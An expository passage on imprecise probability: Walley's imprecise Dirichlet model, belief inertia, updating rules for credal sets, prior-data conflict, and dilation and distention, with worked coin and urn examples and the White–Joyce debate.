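Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model shows how a set can start with no opinion about the next outcome and still learn. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, derives it for any number of categories. For a coin it needs only Beta distributions, a standard family of priors for an unknown rate $\theta$. We can describe a Beta prior by its mean $t$ and its strength $s$, the number of observations it is worth:

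$$f(\theta)\propto \theta^{\,st-1}(1-\theta)^{\,s(1-t)-1}$$

After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, we multiply by the likelihood $\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}$. The exponents add, so the result is another Beta distribution, with strength $n+s$ and mean

$$\frac{k+st}{n+s}$$

This mean is also the probability of heads on the next toss. Walley fixes $s$ and lets $t$ take every value between 0 and 1. As $t$ approaches 0 the prediction approaches its lower bound, and as $t$ approaches 1 it approaches its upper bound, so the interval is

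$$\left[\frac{k}{n+s},\ \frac{k+s}{n+s}\right],\qquad \text{with width } \frac{s}{n+s}$$

We can interpret the bounds by imagining $s$ further tosses whose results we don't know. Counting them all as tails gives the lower bound, and counting them all as heads gives the upper bound.

| Tosses, half of them heads | Interval for $s=2$ | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 |
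| 64 | 0.485 to 0.515 | 0.03 |

A single uniform prior predicts 0.5 in every row.

The model also deals with the problem of the urn's colours, because the probabilities it gives for one colour don't depend on how finely we divide up the others. In Walley's example, we draw three blue marbles, two green and one red from a bag. With $s=2$, the probability that the next is red lies between 1/8 and 3/8. A uniform prior, by contrast, gives 1/5 if we count four possible colours and 1/4 if we count only "red" and "not red".

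The model doesn't specify the value of $s$. As $s$ approaches 0, a single toss that lands heads pushes the probability that every later toss will be heads towards 1. As $s$ grows without limit, in Bernard's words, "You never learn anything!" One reason to choose $s=2$ is that, with two outcomes, the interval is wide enough to include the predictions of the best-known priors meant to express ignorance, including the uniform one, but this doesn't prove that 2 is the right value. After eight tosses the width is 0.20 if $s=2$ and 0.11 if $s=1$, so anyone checking whether an interval has narrowed by the right amount must first say which value they are assuming.

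### Belief inertia

Joyce argued for credal sets on the grounds that a belief shouldn't go beyond the evidence. If we know nothing about a coin, we also have no evidence about how strong a prior should be, so it seems we should include Beta priors of every strength. The set then never narrows, which is called *belief inertia*.

To see why, pick any prediction $x$ between 0 and 1 and ask whether some prior in the set still makes it after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses. We need

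$$\frac{k+st}{n+s}=x,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad t=x+\frac{nx-k}{s}$$

If $s$ is large enough, the last term is small enough that $t$ lies between 0 and 1, so such a prior always exists. Suppose 1,000 tosses give 500 heads. A prior with mean 0.95 and a strength of 8,000 tosses still gives the next toss a 0.9 probability of heads, and one with mean 0.05 and the same strength gives it 0.1. Stronger priors with means nearer 0 or 1 give probabilities as close to 0 or 1 as we like. The interval is therefore (0, 1) before the first toss and stays (0, 1) after every toss.

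The same thing happens with a single hypothesis. In the case of Reuter's letter, a set that starts with every probability from 0 to 1 still contains all of them however many letters we find. The members at 0 and 1 do not move, and the members in between all move towards Linz but still fill the whole range.

Joyce accepts this result. He holds that if we are completely ignorant, we also have no idea how data should change our opinions, and so cannot learn from them. Walley's model supports this. It puts no limits on the probability of heads on the first toss, but it does limit how the tosses are related. With $s=2$, every member gives at least a 2/3 probability that the first two tosses will match. If we allow every value of $s$, that lower bound drops to 1/2, as we would expect if one toss gave no information about another.

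Joyce also mentions that people who don't share his strict view of evidence might avoid the problem by excluding priors whose first prediction is very close to 0 or 1, and priors that rule out whole ranges of values for the coin's rate of heads. Vallinder proves that this isn't enough. Suppose we admit every Beta prior with a mean between 0.4 and 0.6, and then see 1,000 heads in 1,000 tosses. A prior with a mean of 0.405 and a strength of 118,000 still gives heads a probability of only 0.41 on the next toss, while the weakest priors make heads almost certain. The interval of predictions has widened from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.4, 1).

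Vallinder also argues that inertia would affect nearly every belief. A person who must admit every prior compatible with the evidence starts with no evidence, and so with the full range of probabilities for every claim that could be true or false. Knowing an event's objective chance would narrow the range, and so would knowing that a coin is physically symmetrical. But to use the symmetry, the person must already believe, for example, that the time of day doesn't affect coins, and that belief starts with the full range too. The person therefore keeps the full range for any claim that the evidence doesn't strictly prove or refute. Few would accept this as an account of rational belief, and it counts strongly against the rule of admitting every compatible prior, though not against credal sets in general.

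### Merging of opinions

Every one of the Beta priors does learn. After a million tosses, half of them heads, the stubborn prior that was still at 0.9 after a thousand has come down to 0.504. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 says that this kind of agreement is the normal case. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two distributions over an endless sequence of observations $x_1, x_2, \dots$, and suppose that every event with probability 0 under $P$ also has probability 0 under $Q$. Then, with probability 1 according to $Q$,

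$$\sup_{A}\,\big|P(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)-Q(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\big|\;\longrightarrow\;0$$

where $A$ ranges over all events in the future of the sequence. The quantity on the left is the total variation distance, the largest disagreement about any such event. The theorem assumes that both distributions update on the same observations by Bayes' rule and that probabilities add up in the ordinary way over infinitely many events. It also needs a technical condition that keeps the predictions given the past well defined.

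Two people who violate the condition on events of probability 0 may never come to agree. Suppose one is certain that a coin lands heads exactly 90% of the time, and the other is certain that it is fair. The first gives probability 0 to a long-run share of heads of one half, while the second gives it probability 1. They will keep predicting 0.9 and 0.5 whatever they see. Beta priors all spread some probability over every range of rates, so they satisfy the condition and any two of them merge.

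This is consistent with belief inertia. Under the theorem, any two priors nearly agree after enough tosses, but how many is enough depends on the pair. For the set to narrow, one number of tosses must be enough for all its members at once, and no number is when the priors can be arbitrarily strong. Stewart and Nielsen (2022), in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, report that Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld extended the theorem to show that certain credal sets, made by mixing a finite number of distributions, do merge as a whole.

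The theorem also gives no rate at which disagreement shrinks, and disagreement can grow in the short run. Stewart and Nielsen construct an example with four possible outcomes. One distribution gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Their largest disagreement about any event is 0.10. It rises to 0.17 if both learn that the outcome is one of the first two, and to 0.107 if both learn that it is one of the last two. A reader with this credal set therefore knows in advance that learning which pair contains the outcome will push its members further apart. Both distributions are updated correctly, and the theorem still holds because it is only about the limit. A prompt contains a finite amount of evidence, so the limit offers little help in judging what a language model should do with it.

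### Ways out of inertia

The simplest remedy is to cap the strength of the priors. If no prior counts for more than $s$ observations, the interval is the one from Walley's model and its width is at most $s/(n+s)$. Limiting the ratio between the two parameters of the Beta distribution, $st$ and $s(1-t)$, is not enough, because it restricts only the prior's mean and not its strength. Vallinder suggests this limit and says that it makes learning possible, but by Vallinder's own theorem the set still does not move.

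A ceiling goes beyond the evidence, because nothing we know about an untested coin justifies setting it at two observations instead of three. Susanna Rinard objects that any starting point that permits learning will look arbitrary, and that people turned to credal sets to avoid arbitrary numbers. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* presents the problem as a dilemma for anyone who wants beliefs to reflect evidence alone, since they must choose between inertia and a starting point that the evidence doesn't justify. Walley was less worried. He considered a completely empty prior a trivial model of little practical use, and pointed out that priors close to empty can lead to reasonable conclusions. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, likewise argues that inertia is no problem for a large class of credal sets. For practical purposes I think Walley is right,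 because a stated ceiling is an assumption that other people can see and vary, and its effect shrinks as data accumulate.

Lyon replies that the problem comes from taking the model too literally. Beliefs are vague, and an interval with exact ends represents them imperfectly. Lyon proposes a richer model in which each probability belongs to the belief to some degree. As evidence of rain comes in, the bulk of the belief can shift towards 1 even though no value between 0 and 1 drops out completely. This helps with ordinary beliefs but not with total ignorance, since a belief to which every value belongs equally still doesn't move. In that case, Lyon says, a person without evidence has no degree of belief for the model to represent.

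Lyon also has some evidence that it helps to have both an interval and a single number. He asked 350 people to forecast 30 events, giving a best guess and a lower and an upper probability for each. When he averaged the guesses and gave more weight to people with narrower intervals, the Brier score (a measure of squared error) improved by 7.6% on average over equal weighting. The width of people's intervals was therefore some indication of how accurate their guesses were. This result doesn't show how far an interval should narrow after a given piece of evidence.

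Other proposals change how the set responds to evidence. *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences* (Moss 2020) places requirements on the credal set as a whole instead of on each member. One can also discard the priors that predicted the evidence badly. The prior with mean 0.95 and strength 8,000 gave almost no probability to 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, and if we remove it and similar priors, the interval can narrow around 0.5.

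Discarding priors can make the result depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose we drop any prior that gave the latest piece of evidence a probability below 0.3. A prior that gives the first of two reports a probability of 0.5, and the second a probability of 0.4 given the first, is kept. But if it gave the second report only 0.25 at the outset, reading that report first eliminates it, although the total evidence is the same. A fixed cut-off can also eliminate every prior. No prior gives a particular sequence of five heads and five tails a probability above 1 in 1,024, so a cut-off of 0.01 applied to the whole sequence would leave none. Comparing each prior with the best predictor in the set avoids this, but someone still has to choose how far behind the best a prior may fall.

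### Four updating rules and one letter

Reuter's letter can show how much the choice of rule matters. As before, a letter names Linz with probability 0.85 if she grew up there and 0.05 if she grew up in any other town. One reader starts with the full range of probabilities for Linz, and another with the range from 0.10 to 0.40.

| Rule | Start: 0 to 1 | Start: 0.10 to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition every member | 0 to 1 | 0.65 to 0.92 |
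| Dempster's rule | 0.94 to 1 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| Drop priors that gave the letter under a quarter of the best prior's probability, then condition | 0.81 to 1 | 0.65 to 0.92 |
| Keep only the best predictor, then condition | 1 | 0.92 |

Dempster's rule, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster, defines the new upper probability as

$$\overline{P}(A\mid E)=\frac{\sup_{P} P(A\cap E)}{\sup_{P} P(E)}$$

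and gets the lower probability of $A$ by subtracting the upper probability of "not $A$" from 1. It lets the ignorant reader learn a great deal from one letter. The difficulty is that the top and bottom of the fraction can come from different priors. For the reader who starts between 0.10 and 0.40, the largest probability of "another town, and a letter naming Linz" comes from the prior at 0.10, but the largest probability of the letter comes from the prior at 0.40. The resulting lower bound of 0.88 is well above the 0.65 that the more doubtful prior reaches by Bayes' rule. The interval has narrowed further than the members' opinions have.

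Keeping only the best predictor is worse for the ignorant reader, who becomes completely certain after a single letter that could have been wrong. The milder version, which drops only priors that predicted much worse than the best, gives the ignorant reader a range of 0.81 to 1, which looks sensible, and changes nothing for the other reader. But its lower bound depends on the cut-off, and falls to 0.44 if the cut-off is a tenth instead of a quarter. *On Generalized Empirical Bayes Updating* (Augustin, 2019) discusses a family of such rules that lie between conditioning every member and keeping only the best predictor.

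Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, show that someone who starts without prior information can never learn by conditioning every member of the set, however strong the data. They show the same for the Geometric rule, which replaces the largest probabilities in Dempster's fraction with the smallest and so gives a lower bound directly. For the reader who starts between 0.10 and 0.40, the Geometric rule gives 0.65 to 0.77, which doesn't overlap with the interval from Dempster's rule. Gong and Meng conclude that no automatic procedure can replace judgement about what the imprecise model left out. Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, agree that no single operation deserves to be called "the" update.

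Conditioning every prior in the set remains the most widely used rule. Its advantage is that each number in the final interval is the posterior of some prior in the set. However, Augustin warns in *On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures* that someone who updates this way and then chooses may do worse than someone who chose a complete plan before seeing the data. With a single prior, the two approaches recommend the same acts.

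### When the data contradict the prior

Walley's model narrows at the same rate whatever the data. After eight tosses with $s=2$, the interval for the probability of heads is 0.20 wide whether four or all eight came up heads. This suits someone who had no expectations, but someone who expected mostly heads and saw none should arguably become less sure.

A single Beta prior can't show this either. *Generalized Bayesian Inference with Sets of Conjugate Priors* (Walter, 2015) suggests trying a prior with mean 0.75 and a strength of 8 on two sets of data. Twelve successes in 16 trials match the prior and give a posterior mean of 0.75. No successes in 16 trials conflict with the prior, and averaging the two gives a posterior mean of 0.25. The standard deviation for the rate falls from 0.144 to 0.087 in both cases, so the reported uncertainty doesn't reflect the conflict.

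A set of priors with one fixed strength has the same fault, because its width depends only on the number of trials. Walter, Augustin and Coolen (2011), in *On Prior-Data Conflict in Predictive Bernoulli Inferences*, examine Walley's remedy, which is to let the strength vary as well as the mean. Suppose the prior means run from $\underline{t}$ to $\overline{t}$ and the strengths from $\underline{s}$ to $\overline{s}$. After $k$ successes in $n$ trials, the width is

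$$\frac{\overline{s}\,(\overline{t}-\underline{t})}{\overline{s}+n}\;+\;\frac{\overline{s}-\underline{s}}{(\underline{s}+n)(\overline{s}+n)}\,d$$

where $d$ is the distance from $k$ to the range of successes that the priors expected, $n\underline{t}$ to $n\overline{t}$. The first term shrinks as data arrive. The second is zero if the data fall inside the expected range and grows with the size of the surprise.

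A set of priors with means from 0.7 to 0.8 and strengths equivalent to 1 to 8 observations starts with an interval of width 0.10. Under these priors, the expected number of successes in eight trials is between 5.6 and 6.4. Six successes fall within that range, and the interval narrows to 0.725–0.775, a width of 0.05. If there are no successes, the weakest prior with mean 0.7 gives a posterior mean of 0.08, while the strongest prior with mean 0.8 gives 0.40. The width is then about 0.32, more than three times the starting width. The set now includes both the view that the priors were wrong and the view that eight trials are too few to overturn them, with no basis so far for choosing between the two.

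The interval narrows with more data. If 80 trials produce no successes, it runs from 0.01 to 0.07. A language model that reported a wider range after eight surprising results and a narrower one after 80 would be reasonable by this standard. Whether eight results should widen its range depends on the model's prior and how strong that prior was, and an experimenter who sees only the prompt may know neither.

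The remedy is rather abrupt. Walter and colleagues point out that if the highest prior mean is 0.6, seven successes in ten trials already count as conflict, which seems too sensitive. Single trials are more of a problem, because the result is either no successes or one, which nearly always falls outside the expected range. In the example above, the interval widens whatever happens on the first trial, from 0.10 to 0.17 after a success and to 0.36 after a failure. (This resembles dilation, but strict dilation also requires each new interval to contain the old one, which isn't the case here.) *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (Walter and Coolen, 2016) uses a different set of priors, boat-shaped when plotted, so that unusually close agreement between prior and data gives extra precision.

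Evidence can also widen an interval by undermining earlier evidence. Lyon imagines an urn of 100 balls, 30 black and the rest red or blue, so the probability of drawing blue lies between 0 and 0.7. A friend we usually trust says 30 to 60 of the balls are blue, which narrows the range to 0.3–0.6. Then a friend we trust more convinces us that the first was lying, and the range returns to roughly 0–0.7.

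Credal width is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence someone has. Walley tentatively proposed it as one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that two equally reliable witnesses may disagree about which way a coin is biased. Their testimony is evidence but may leave the interval wide. In the example with eight failures, the interval is wider after all eight observations than before the first.

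## Dilation: evidence that widens a set of probabilities whatever it shows

In the last section, a letter naming Linz widened one reader's range for Linz from 0.01–0.10 to 0.15–0.65. A letter naming another town would have narrowed that range to 0.002–0.017, so nobody could tell beforehand whether it would widen or narrow. With some credal sets, the range for a claim widens whatever the observation shows, so we know before looking that our opinion will become less precise. This is called *dilation*. Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld pointed it out to I. J. Good in response to his argument for free evidence, and Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, were the first to study it systematically.

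### A fair coin and the weather in Linz

Take a claim $C$ and an observation with several possible results, exactly one of which will occur. The observation dilates $C$ if, for every result $B$,

$$\underline{P}(C\mid B)<\underline{P}(C)\le\overline{P}(C)<\overline{P}(C\mid B)$$

The new interval must contain the old one with room to spare at both ends, and this must happen for every result. (Some papers also count cases with room at only one end, and call the version above strict dilation.)

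In the standard example, someone tosses a fair coin and hides it. Let $A$ be an event unrelated to the coin, such as rain in Linz on the day of Anna Reuter's first concert. The probability of rain, $p$, varies across the members of our credal set, but in every member heads has probability 0.5 and is independent of rain.

A truthful friend who knows both facts now tells us whether "heads if and only if rain" is true. Call it a match if the coin landed heads and it rained, or if the coin landed tails and it stayed dry. For a member with probability $p$ for rain,

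$$P(\text{match})=\tfrac12p+\tfrac12(1-p)=\tfrac12$$

$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{match})=\frac{P(\text{heads and rain})}{P(\text{match})}=\frac{\tfrac12p}{\tfrac12}=p$$

$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{no match})=\frac{P(\text{heads and dry})}{P(\text{no match})}=\frac{\tfrac12(1-p)}{\tfrac12}=1-p$$

If we know nothing about the weather and $p$ runs from 0 to 1, the probability of heads goes from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1, whichever answer our friend gives. If old weather records confine $p$ to between 0.4 and 0.6, the effect is milder:

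| Probability of rain | Heads, before | Heads, after "match" | Heads, after "no match" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Interval for heads | 0.5 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.4–0.6 |

Each row follows the rules for single distributions, because its two possible posteriors average to 0.5. No member becomes less sure about the coin. For the members at 0.4 and 0.6, the entropy of heads or tails falls from 1 bit before the announcement to 0.97 bits after it. The interval widens because the members now disagree about which side is more likely, and that disagreement depends on the weather.

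Imprecision about the rain is not enough to produce dilation. If $p$ ran from 0.1 to 0.3, "match" would give heads a range of 0.1–0.3 and "no match" a range of 0.7–0.9, neither of which contains 0.5. Our friend's answer would then be ordinary evidence about the coin, because it would move the probability of heads in the same direction for every member of the set.

Peter Walley's version uses only two tosses of a fair coin, where the second toss may depend on the first in some way we know nothing about. Each toss has a probability of 0.5 of landing heads, but the probability of two heads can be anything from 0 (if the second toss always differs from the first) to 0.5 (if it always matches). If we see the second toss land heads, the probability that the first did too is the probability of two heads divided by 0.5, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The range for the first toss is the same if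 we see the second land tails.

### Why the set must contain independence

Seidenfeld and Wasserman traced dilation to the correlation between the claim and the observation. Write

$$S_P(C,B)=\frac{P(C\cap B)}{P(C)\,P(B)}$$

which is 1 when distribution $P$ makes $C$ and $B$ independent, above 1 when it makes them positively correlated, and below 1 when it makes them negatively correlated. They call the distributions with a value of exactly 1 the surface of independence. Their theorem states that if an observation dilates $C$, and the credal set is closed and convex, then for every result $B$ the set contains a distribution on that surface. (A closed set includes its end points, and a convex set includes every mixture of its members.)

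The proof starts with a member that gives $C$ the lowest probability after $B$. Because of dilation, that probability is below every member's prior for $C$, including this member's own, so for this member $B$ counts against $C$. Likewise, for a member that gives $C$ the highest probability after $B$, $B$ counts in favour of $C$. As we shift the weight in a mixture of these two distributions from the first to the second, the correlation between $C$ and $B$ changes continuously from negative to positive, so it is zero for some mixture. That mixture makes $C$ and $B$ independent, and it belongs to the set if the set is convex.

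In the coin example, $S_P(\text{heads},\text{match})=2p$. "Match" is evidence for tails under members with $p$ below 0.5 and evidence for heads under members with $p$ above 0.5, while the member at $p=0.5$ is on the surface. Dilation occurs exactly when the range of $p$ extends to both sides of 0.5. Convexity matters to the theorem because a set with only two members, at 0.1 and 0.9, also dilates but has no member on the surface, although an equal mixture of the two is on it.

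A set can cross the surface without dilating. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, worked out the case of two distributions and their mixtures, where $C$ and $B$ are correlated equally strongly in the two distributions but in opposite directions. Such a set dilates only if its members disagree more about the connection between $C$ and $B$ than about $C$ itself, in a sense the formula makes exact. Suppose one distribution gives $C$ a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6, and both give $B$ a probability of 0.5. Let $\gamma$ be the amount by which the probability of "$C$ and $B$" falls below its value under independence in the first distribution and exceeds it in the second.

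| $\gamma$ | Interval for $C$, before | After $B$ | After "not $B$" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.3–0.7 | exactly 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.1–0.9 | 0.3–0.7 |

With the weaker correlations, one result widens the interval and the other removes the disagreement completely. Only the stronger correlations produce dilation.

A test that covers every case proved harder to state. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, proposed that dilation occurs exactly when, for every result, the claim and the result are negatively correlated in all members of the set close to the lowest posterior and positively correlated in all those close to the highest. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, refuted this with two distributions over four outcomes. The set of these distributions and their mixtures passes the test, but one of the two results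 moves the interval for the claim from 0.25–0.625 to 0.273–0.833. This isn't dilation, because the new interval leaves out the bottom of the old one.

Pedersen and Wheeler (2019), in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, accepted the counterexample and showed that dilation can be asymmetric even though correlation is symmetric. If we reverse the roles and learn whether the claim is true, the probability of that same result does dilate, from 0.25–0.458 to either 0.20–0.83 or 0.06–0.89, depending on what we learn. Their repaired theorem compares each member's posterior with the bounds of the whole set instead of with that member's own prior. It is correct, though it comes close to restating the definition. The correlation theorem is more useful for diagnosis because it gives us a reason to check whether the evidence could count either for or against the claim.

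### How far dilation goes and whether data cure it

Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman measured the extent of dilation by adding how far the lower bound falls to how far the upper bound rises, then taking the smallest total over the possible results. For the coin, the extent is 0.2 if the probability of rain ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and 1 if it ranges from 0 to 1. Pedersen and Wheeler object that the measure can be positive when no dilation has occurred. Nielsen and Stewart's counterexample is such a case, with an extent of about 0.19.

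Many credal sets in statistics are prone to dilation. One common kind starts with a single distribution $P$ and allows a small probability $\varepsilon$ that it is wrong, in which case any distribution could be correct. Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that if $P$ makes two events independent, each with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, learning about one dilates the other for every $\varepsilon$ above zero. Suppose both events have a probability of 0.5 under $P$, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The interval for each starts at 0.45–0.55, and learning whether the other occurred widens it to 0.41–0.59. It widens because the set includes distributions under which the events are not independent.

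Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1997), in *Divisive Conditioning*, showed that in certain models of this general type, dilation occurs even as the amount of data grows without limit, and they worked out its rate. More data therefore don't always prevent dilation. But dilation is less of a problem when the probability of the data depends in a known way on an unknown quantity. Wasserman and Seidenfeld consider priors for a coin's rate of heads that fix the probability of each of $k$ equal intervals but leave open how it is spread within them. With ten intervals of probability 0.1 each, one toss dilates only the middle two. The probability of the interval from 0.4 to 0.5 goes from exactly 0.10 to 0.07–0.11 after heads and 0.09–0.13 after tails. With a hundred intervals, again only the middle two dilate, and these cover a fiftieth of the range instead of a fifth.

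In the coin example, whether more data reduces dilation depends on what we observe. Suppose we replace the rain with a second coin whose bias is unknown but fixed, and toss both coins many times. If we hear only "match" or "no match" after each round, we learn nothing about the second coin, because each report has a probability of one half whatever the coin's bias. The probability for the hundredth fair toss therefore dilates as much as for the first. If we also see the fair coin after each round, we can work out how the second one landed. When we next hear "match", before seeing the fair coin, our range for heads on the fair coin is the same as our range for heads on the second coin, which narrows in Walley's model as the rounds accumulate.

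### Distention

Herron and colleagues contrasted dilation with the merging of opinions, the theorem by Blackwell and Dubins that makes two suitable distributions agree in the long run. Stewart and Nielsen reply that this compares different things. Dilation concerns a single claim, whereas the merging theorem concerns the total variation distance, the largest disagreement about any event at all. To find the real counterpart of merging, they define the diameter of a credal set as the greatest such distance between any two of its members:

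$$d(\mathcal{P})=\sup_{P,Q\in\mathcal{P}}\ \sup_{A}\,|P(A)-Q(A)|$$

*Distention* occurs when the diameter grows after every possible result. In the previous section's example, the largest disagreement between two distributions rose from 0.10 to either 0.17 or 0.107, depending on the result. No observation on those four outcomes dilates any event, so distention can occur without dilation. Distention requires at least four outcomes because, with three or fewer, one result of any informative observation identifies the outcome exactly, and the distributions then agree completely.

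The coin example shows the reverse. Suppose the credal set has two members, which give rain probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Before the announcement, their largest disagreement is 0.8, about rain. Afterwards it is still 0.8, but they now disagree by that much about heads too, so the interval for heads has widened from a point to 0.1–0.9.

This supports Constantinos Goutis's explanation, in a published comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld, that dilation reveals uncertainty that was already there. The probability of heads can be precise even when the probability of "heads and rain" is imprecise, and the announcement exposes that imprecision.

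Whether overall uncertainty grows under distention also depends on how we measure it. In the four-outcome example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the second distribution from the first falls from 0.100 bits to 0.082 after one result and 0.050 after the other. It could not have risen after both, because the original divergence equals the part due to the observation plus the average of what remains afterwards, so that average can't exceed the original. Stewart and Nielsen caution against drawing general lessons from a single measure.

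They also note that both effects seem less strange if we think of each member of a set as a different person. Two forecasters who give rain chances of 10% and 90% will agree that a fair coin has a 50% chance of heads. If they then learn that the coin landed heads if and only if it rained, they will disagree about the coin as much as they did about the weather, and few people would blame either of them for this.

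### Foreseeing a wider belief and paying not to have it

But a credal set is supposed to represent one person's belief, and for one person the result looks worse. Under the principle of reflection, if we foresee holding a rational belief later, we should hold it now. If we know that tomorrow's evidence will convince us that a bridge is unsafe, we should already think it unsafe. In the coin example with rain at 0.4–0.6, we know that our interval for heads will be 0.4–0.6 whatever our friend announces. By reflection, it should be 0.4–0.6 already, even though we know the coin is fair.

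Wasserman and Seidenfeld state a similar requirement in terms of bets. If we would refuse a gamble after every possible result, even with a small fixed bonus added, we shouldn't accept it now. Suppose a gamble wins 50 cents on heads and loses 50 cents on tails. Every member of the set gives it an expected value of zero, so by their definition it is acceptable now. After either announcement its lowest expected value is −10 cents, so we would refuse it even with a 5-cent bonus. The mirror image of this requirement is that we should accept now any gamble we would accept after every result, even at a small charge. The two are equivalent for a single distribution but not for credal sets. Walley called violations of the mirror image incoherent, but not the violations of the first requirement that dilation causes. Wasserman finds violations of either unacceptable.

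Reflection has less force here than it first seems to, because the two possible later beliefs are different credal sets, even though both give the same interval for heads. After "match", the members that favour heads are the ones that favour rain, and after "no match" they are the ones that favour dry weather. There is therefore no single later belief to adopt in advance. Each member's two possible posteriors for heads average to 0.5, its present probability. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it does not help someone deciding on a bet that depends only on heads.

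Dilation can make free information unwelcome to someone who judges each act by its lowest expected value. Suppose we can pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 on heads. Before the announcement, every probability in the set gives an expected profit of 5 cents. After either announcement, the expected profit ranges from −5 cents to 15 cents, so this person will decline the ticket. They can foresee this, and would pay up to 5 cents not to hear the announcement. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld call such a payment "negative tuition". The objection to credal sets is that they permit or even require people to choose in deliberate ignorance. This goes against the advice Good drew from his theorem, which Pedersen and Wheeler call Good's Principle.

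Good's theorem still holds for each member of the set. Someone who held only the 0.6 probability of rain would buy the ticket after "match", decline it after "no match", and expect to make 7.5 cents instead of 5. Someone who held only the 0.4 probability would do the opposite and expect the same amount. Each would pay up to 2.5 cents to hear the announcement, but the person who holds the whole set would pay 5 cents to avoid it.

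The loss also depends on the decision rule. A rule that permits any act that is best under some member of the set would let us buy the ticket after either announcement. The plan "buy the ticket whatever I hear" has an expected profit of exactly 5 cents under every member, so someone who could commit to that plan beforehand would have no reason to avoid the announcement. The loss arises when a cautious person decides again after hearing it. This is a real drawback of combining the cautious rule with step-by-step choice, but it doesn't show that 0.4–0.6 misrepresents the evidence about the coin.

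### White against Joyce

The philosopher Roger White thinks the coin example refutes credal sets altogether. He argues that we know the coin is fair, and we seem to learn nothing about the toss by hearing that it matches something about which we are completely ignorant, so our probability for heads should stay at 0.5.

Suppose the probability of heads stays at 0.5 after either announcement. After "match", heads and rain are either both true or both false, so they must have the same probability, and rain must also be at 0.5. After "no match", heads and dry weather must have the same probability, so rain is again at 0.5. Since rain would have a probability of 0.5 after either announcement, each member of the set must have given it 0.5 from the start. Anyone who holds that heads stays at 0.5 must therefore give up the imprecise belief about rain. White accepts this, since the principle of indifference,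 which treats possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them, assigns 0.5 to rain anyway.

James Joyce replies that an announcement can be uninformative in two ways. It may be independent of the coin, in which case every member of the set still assigns heads 0.5 after the announcement, or it may be connected with the coin in a way we can't interpret. Joyce takes the example to be the second kind and sees no justification for treating the announcement as independent. He calls it "highly evidentially relevant" to heads even for someone with no idea about the weather.

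If we heard "match" and then learned from a weather report that it rained, we would know that the coin landed heads. Without the announcement, the report would give us no information about the coin. The announcement links the coin to the rain, and leaving our belief exactly as it was would ignore that link.

White's appeal to known chances is also weaker than it sounds, because we can't rely on a known chance once we have information about how the particular toss came out. If records showed a 90% chance of rain, everyone would raise their probability of heads to 0.9 after learning "match", however fair the coin. The underlying disagreement is whether ignorance of the weather should count as a probability of 0.5. The coin example can't settle that, because each side's answer to it depends on its existing position. Joyce has the better argument on the narrower question of whether someone with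 an imprecise belief about rain should widen their belief about the coin.

### Changing the rule or restricting the sets

Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine two strategies for keeping credal sets while avoiding dilation. One is to change the rule for updating the set, and the other is to allow only sets that never dilate.

The rules that the previous section applied to Reuter's letter do not prevent dilation in the coin example. Two of them discard members of the set that gave the evidence a relatively low probability, but every member gives "match" a probability of exactly one half, so they discard none. Dempster's rule gives 0.4–0.6, just as conditioning does, because its denominator is one half for every member.

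A rule that prevents dilation has to disregard some of the evidence. Pedersen and Wheeler describe two such rules. Henry Kyburg's theory always uses the most precise estimate available, which here would keep heads at 0.5, but it conflicts with Bayesian conditioning. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern propose checking beforehand whether updating a claim on a piece of evidence is worthwhile. Both let us keep a precise probability for heads. But a cautious person who keeps 0.5 for heads and 0.4–0.6 for rain after hearing "match" would pay 50 cents for a \$1 ticket on heads and only 40 cents for a \$1 ticket on rain, even though the two tickets are now certain to pay the same amount.

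Restricting the sets looks more promising at first. For sets built around the uniform distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1, Wasserman and Seidenfeld found exactly one type that never dilates. A set of this type contains all distributions whose highest density is at most $k$ times their lowest. Since $k can be as large as we like, whether a set dilates depends on its shape rather than its size.

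Wasserman and Seidenfeld also proved that this immunity disappears when suitable independent coins are added. If a set gives even one event an imprecise probability between 0 and 1, adding such coins always produces dilation somewhere. Suppose the range for rain is 0.6–0.8. This range lies entirely above 0.5, so learning whether a fair coin matches rain causes no dilation. Then add a second coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The event "rain, and heads on the second coin" has a range of 0.42–0.56, which extends to both sides of 0.5. If our friend tells us whether the fair coin matches that event, the probability of heads on the fair coin dilates to 0.42–0.56 or 0.44–0.58. Anyone who accepts that such coins exist can therefore rule out dilation only by using single probabilities.

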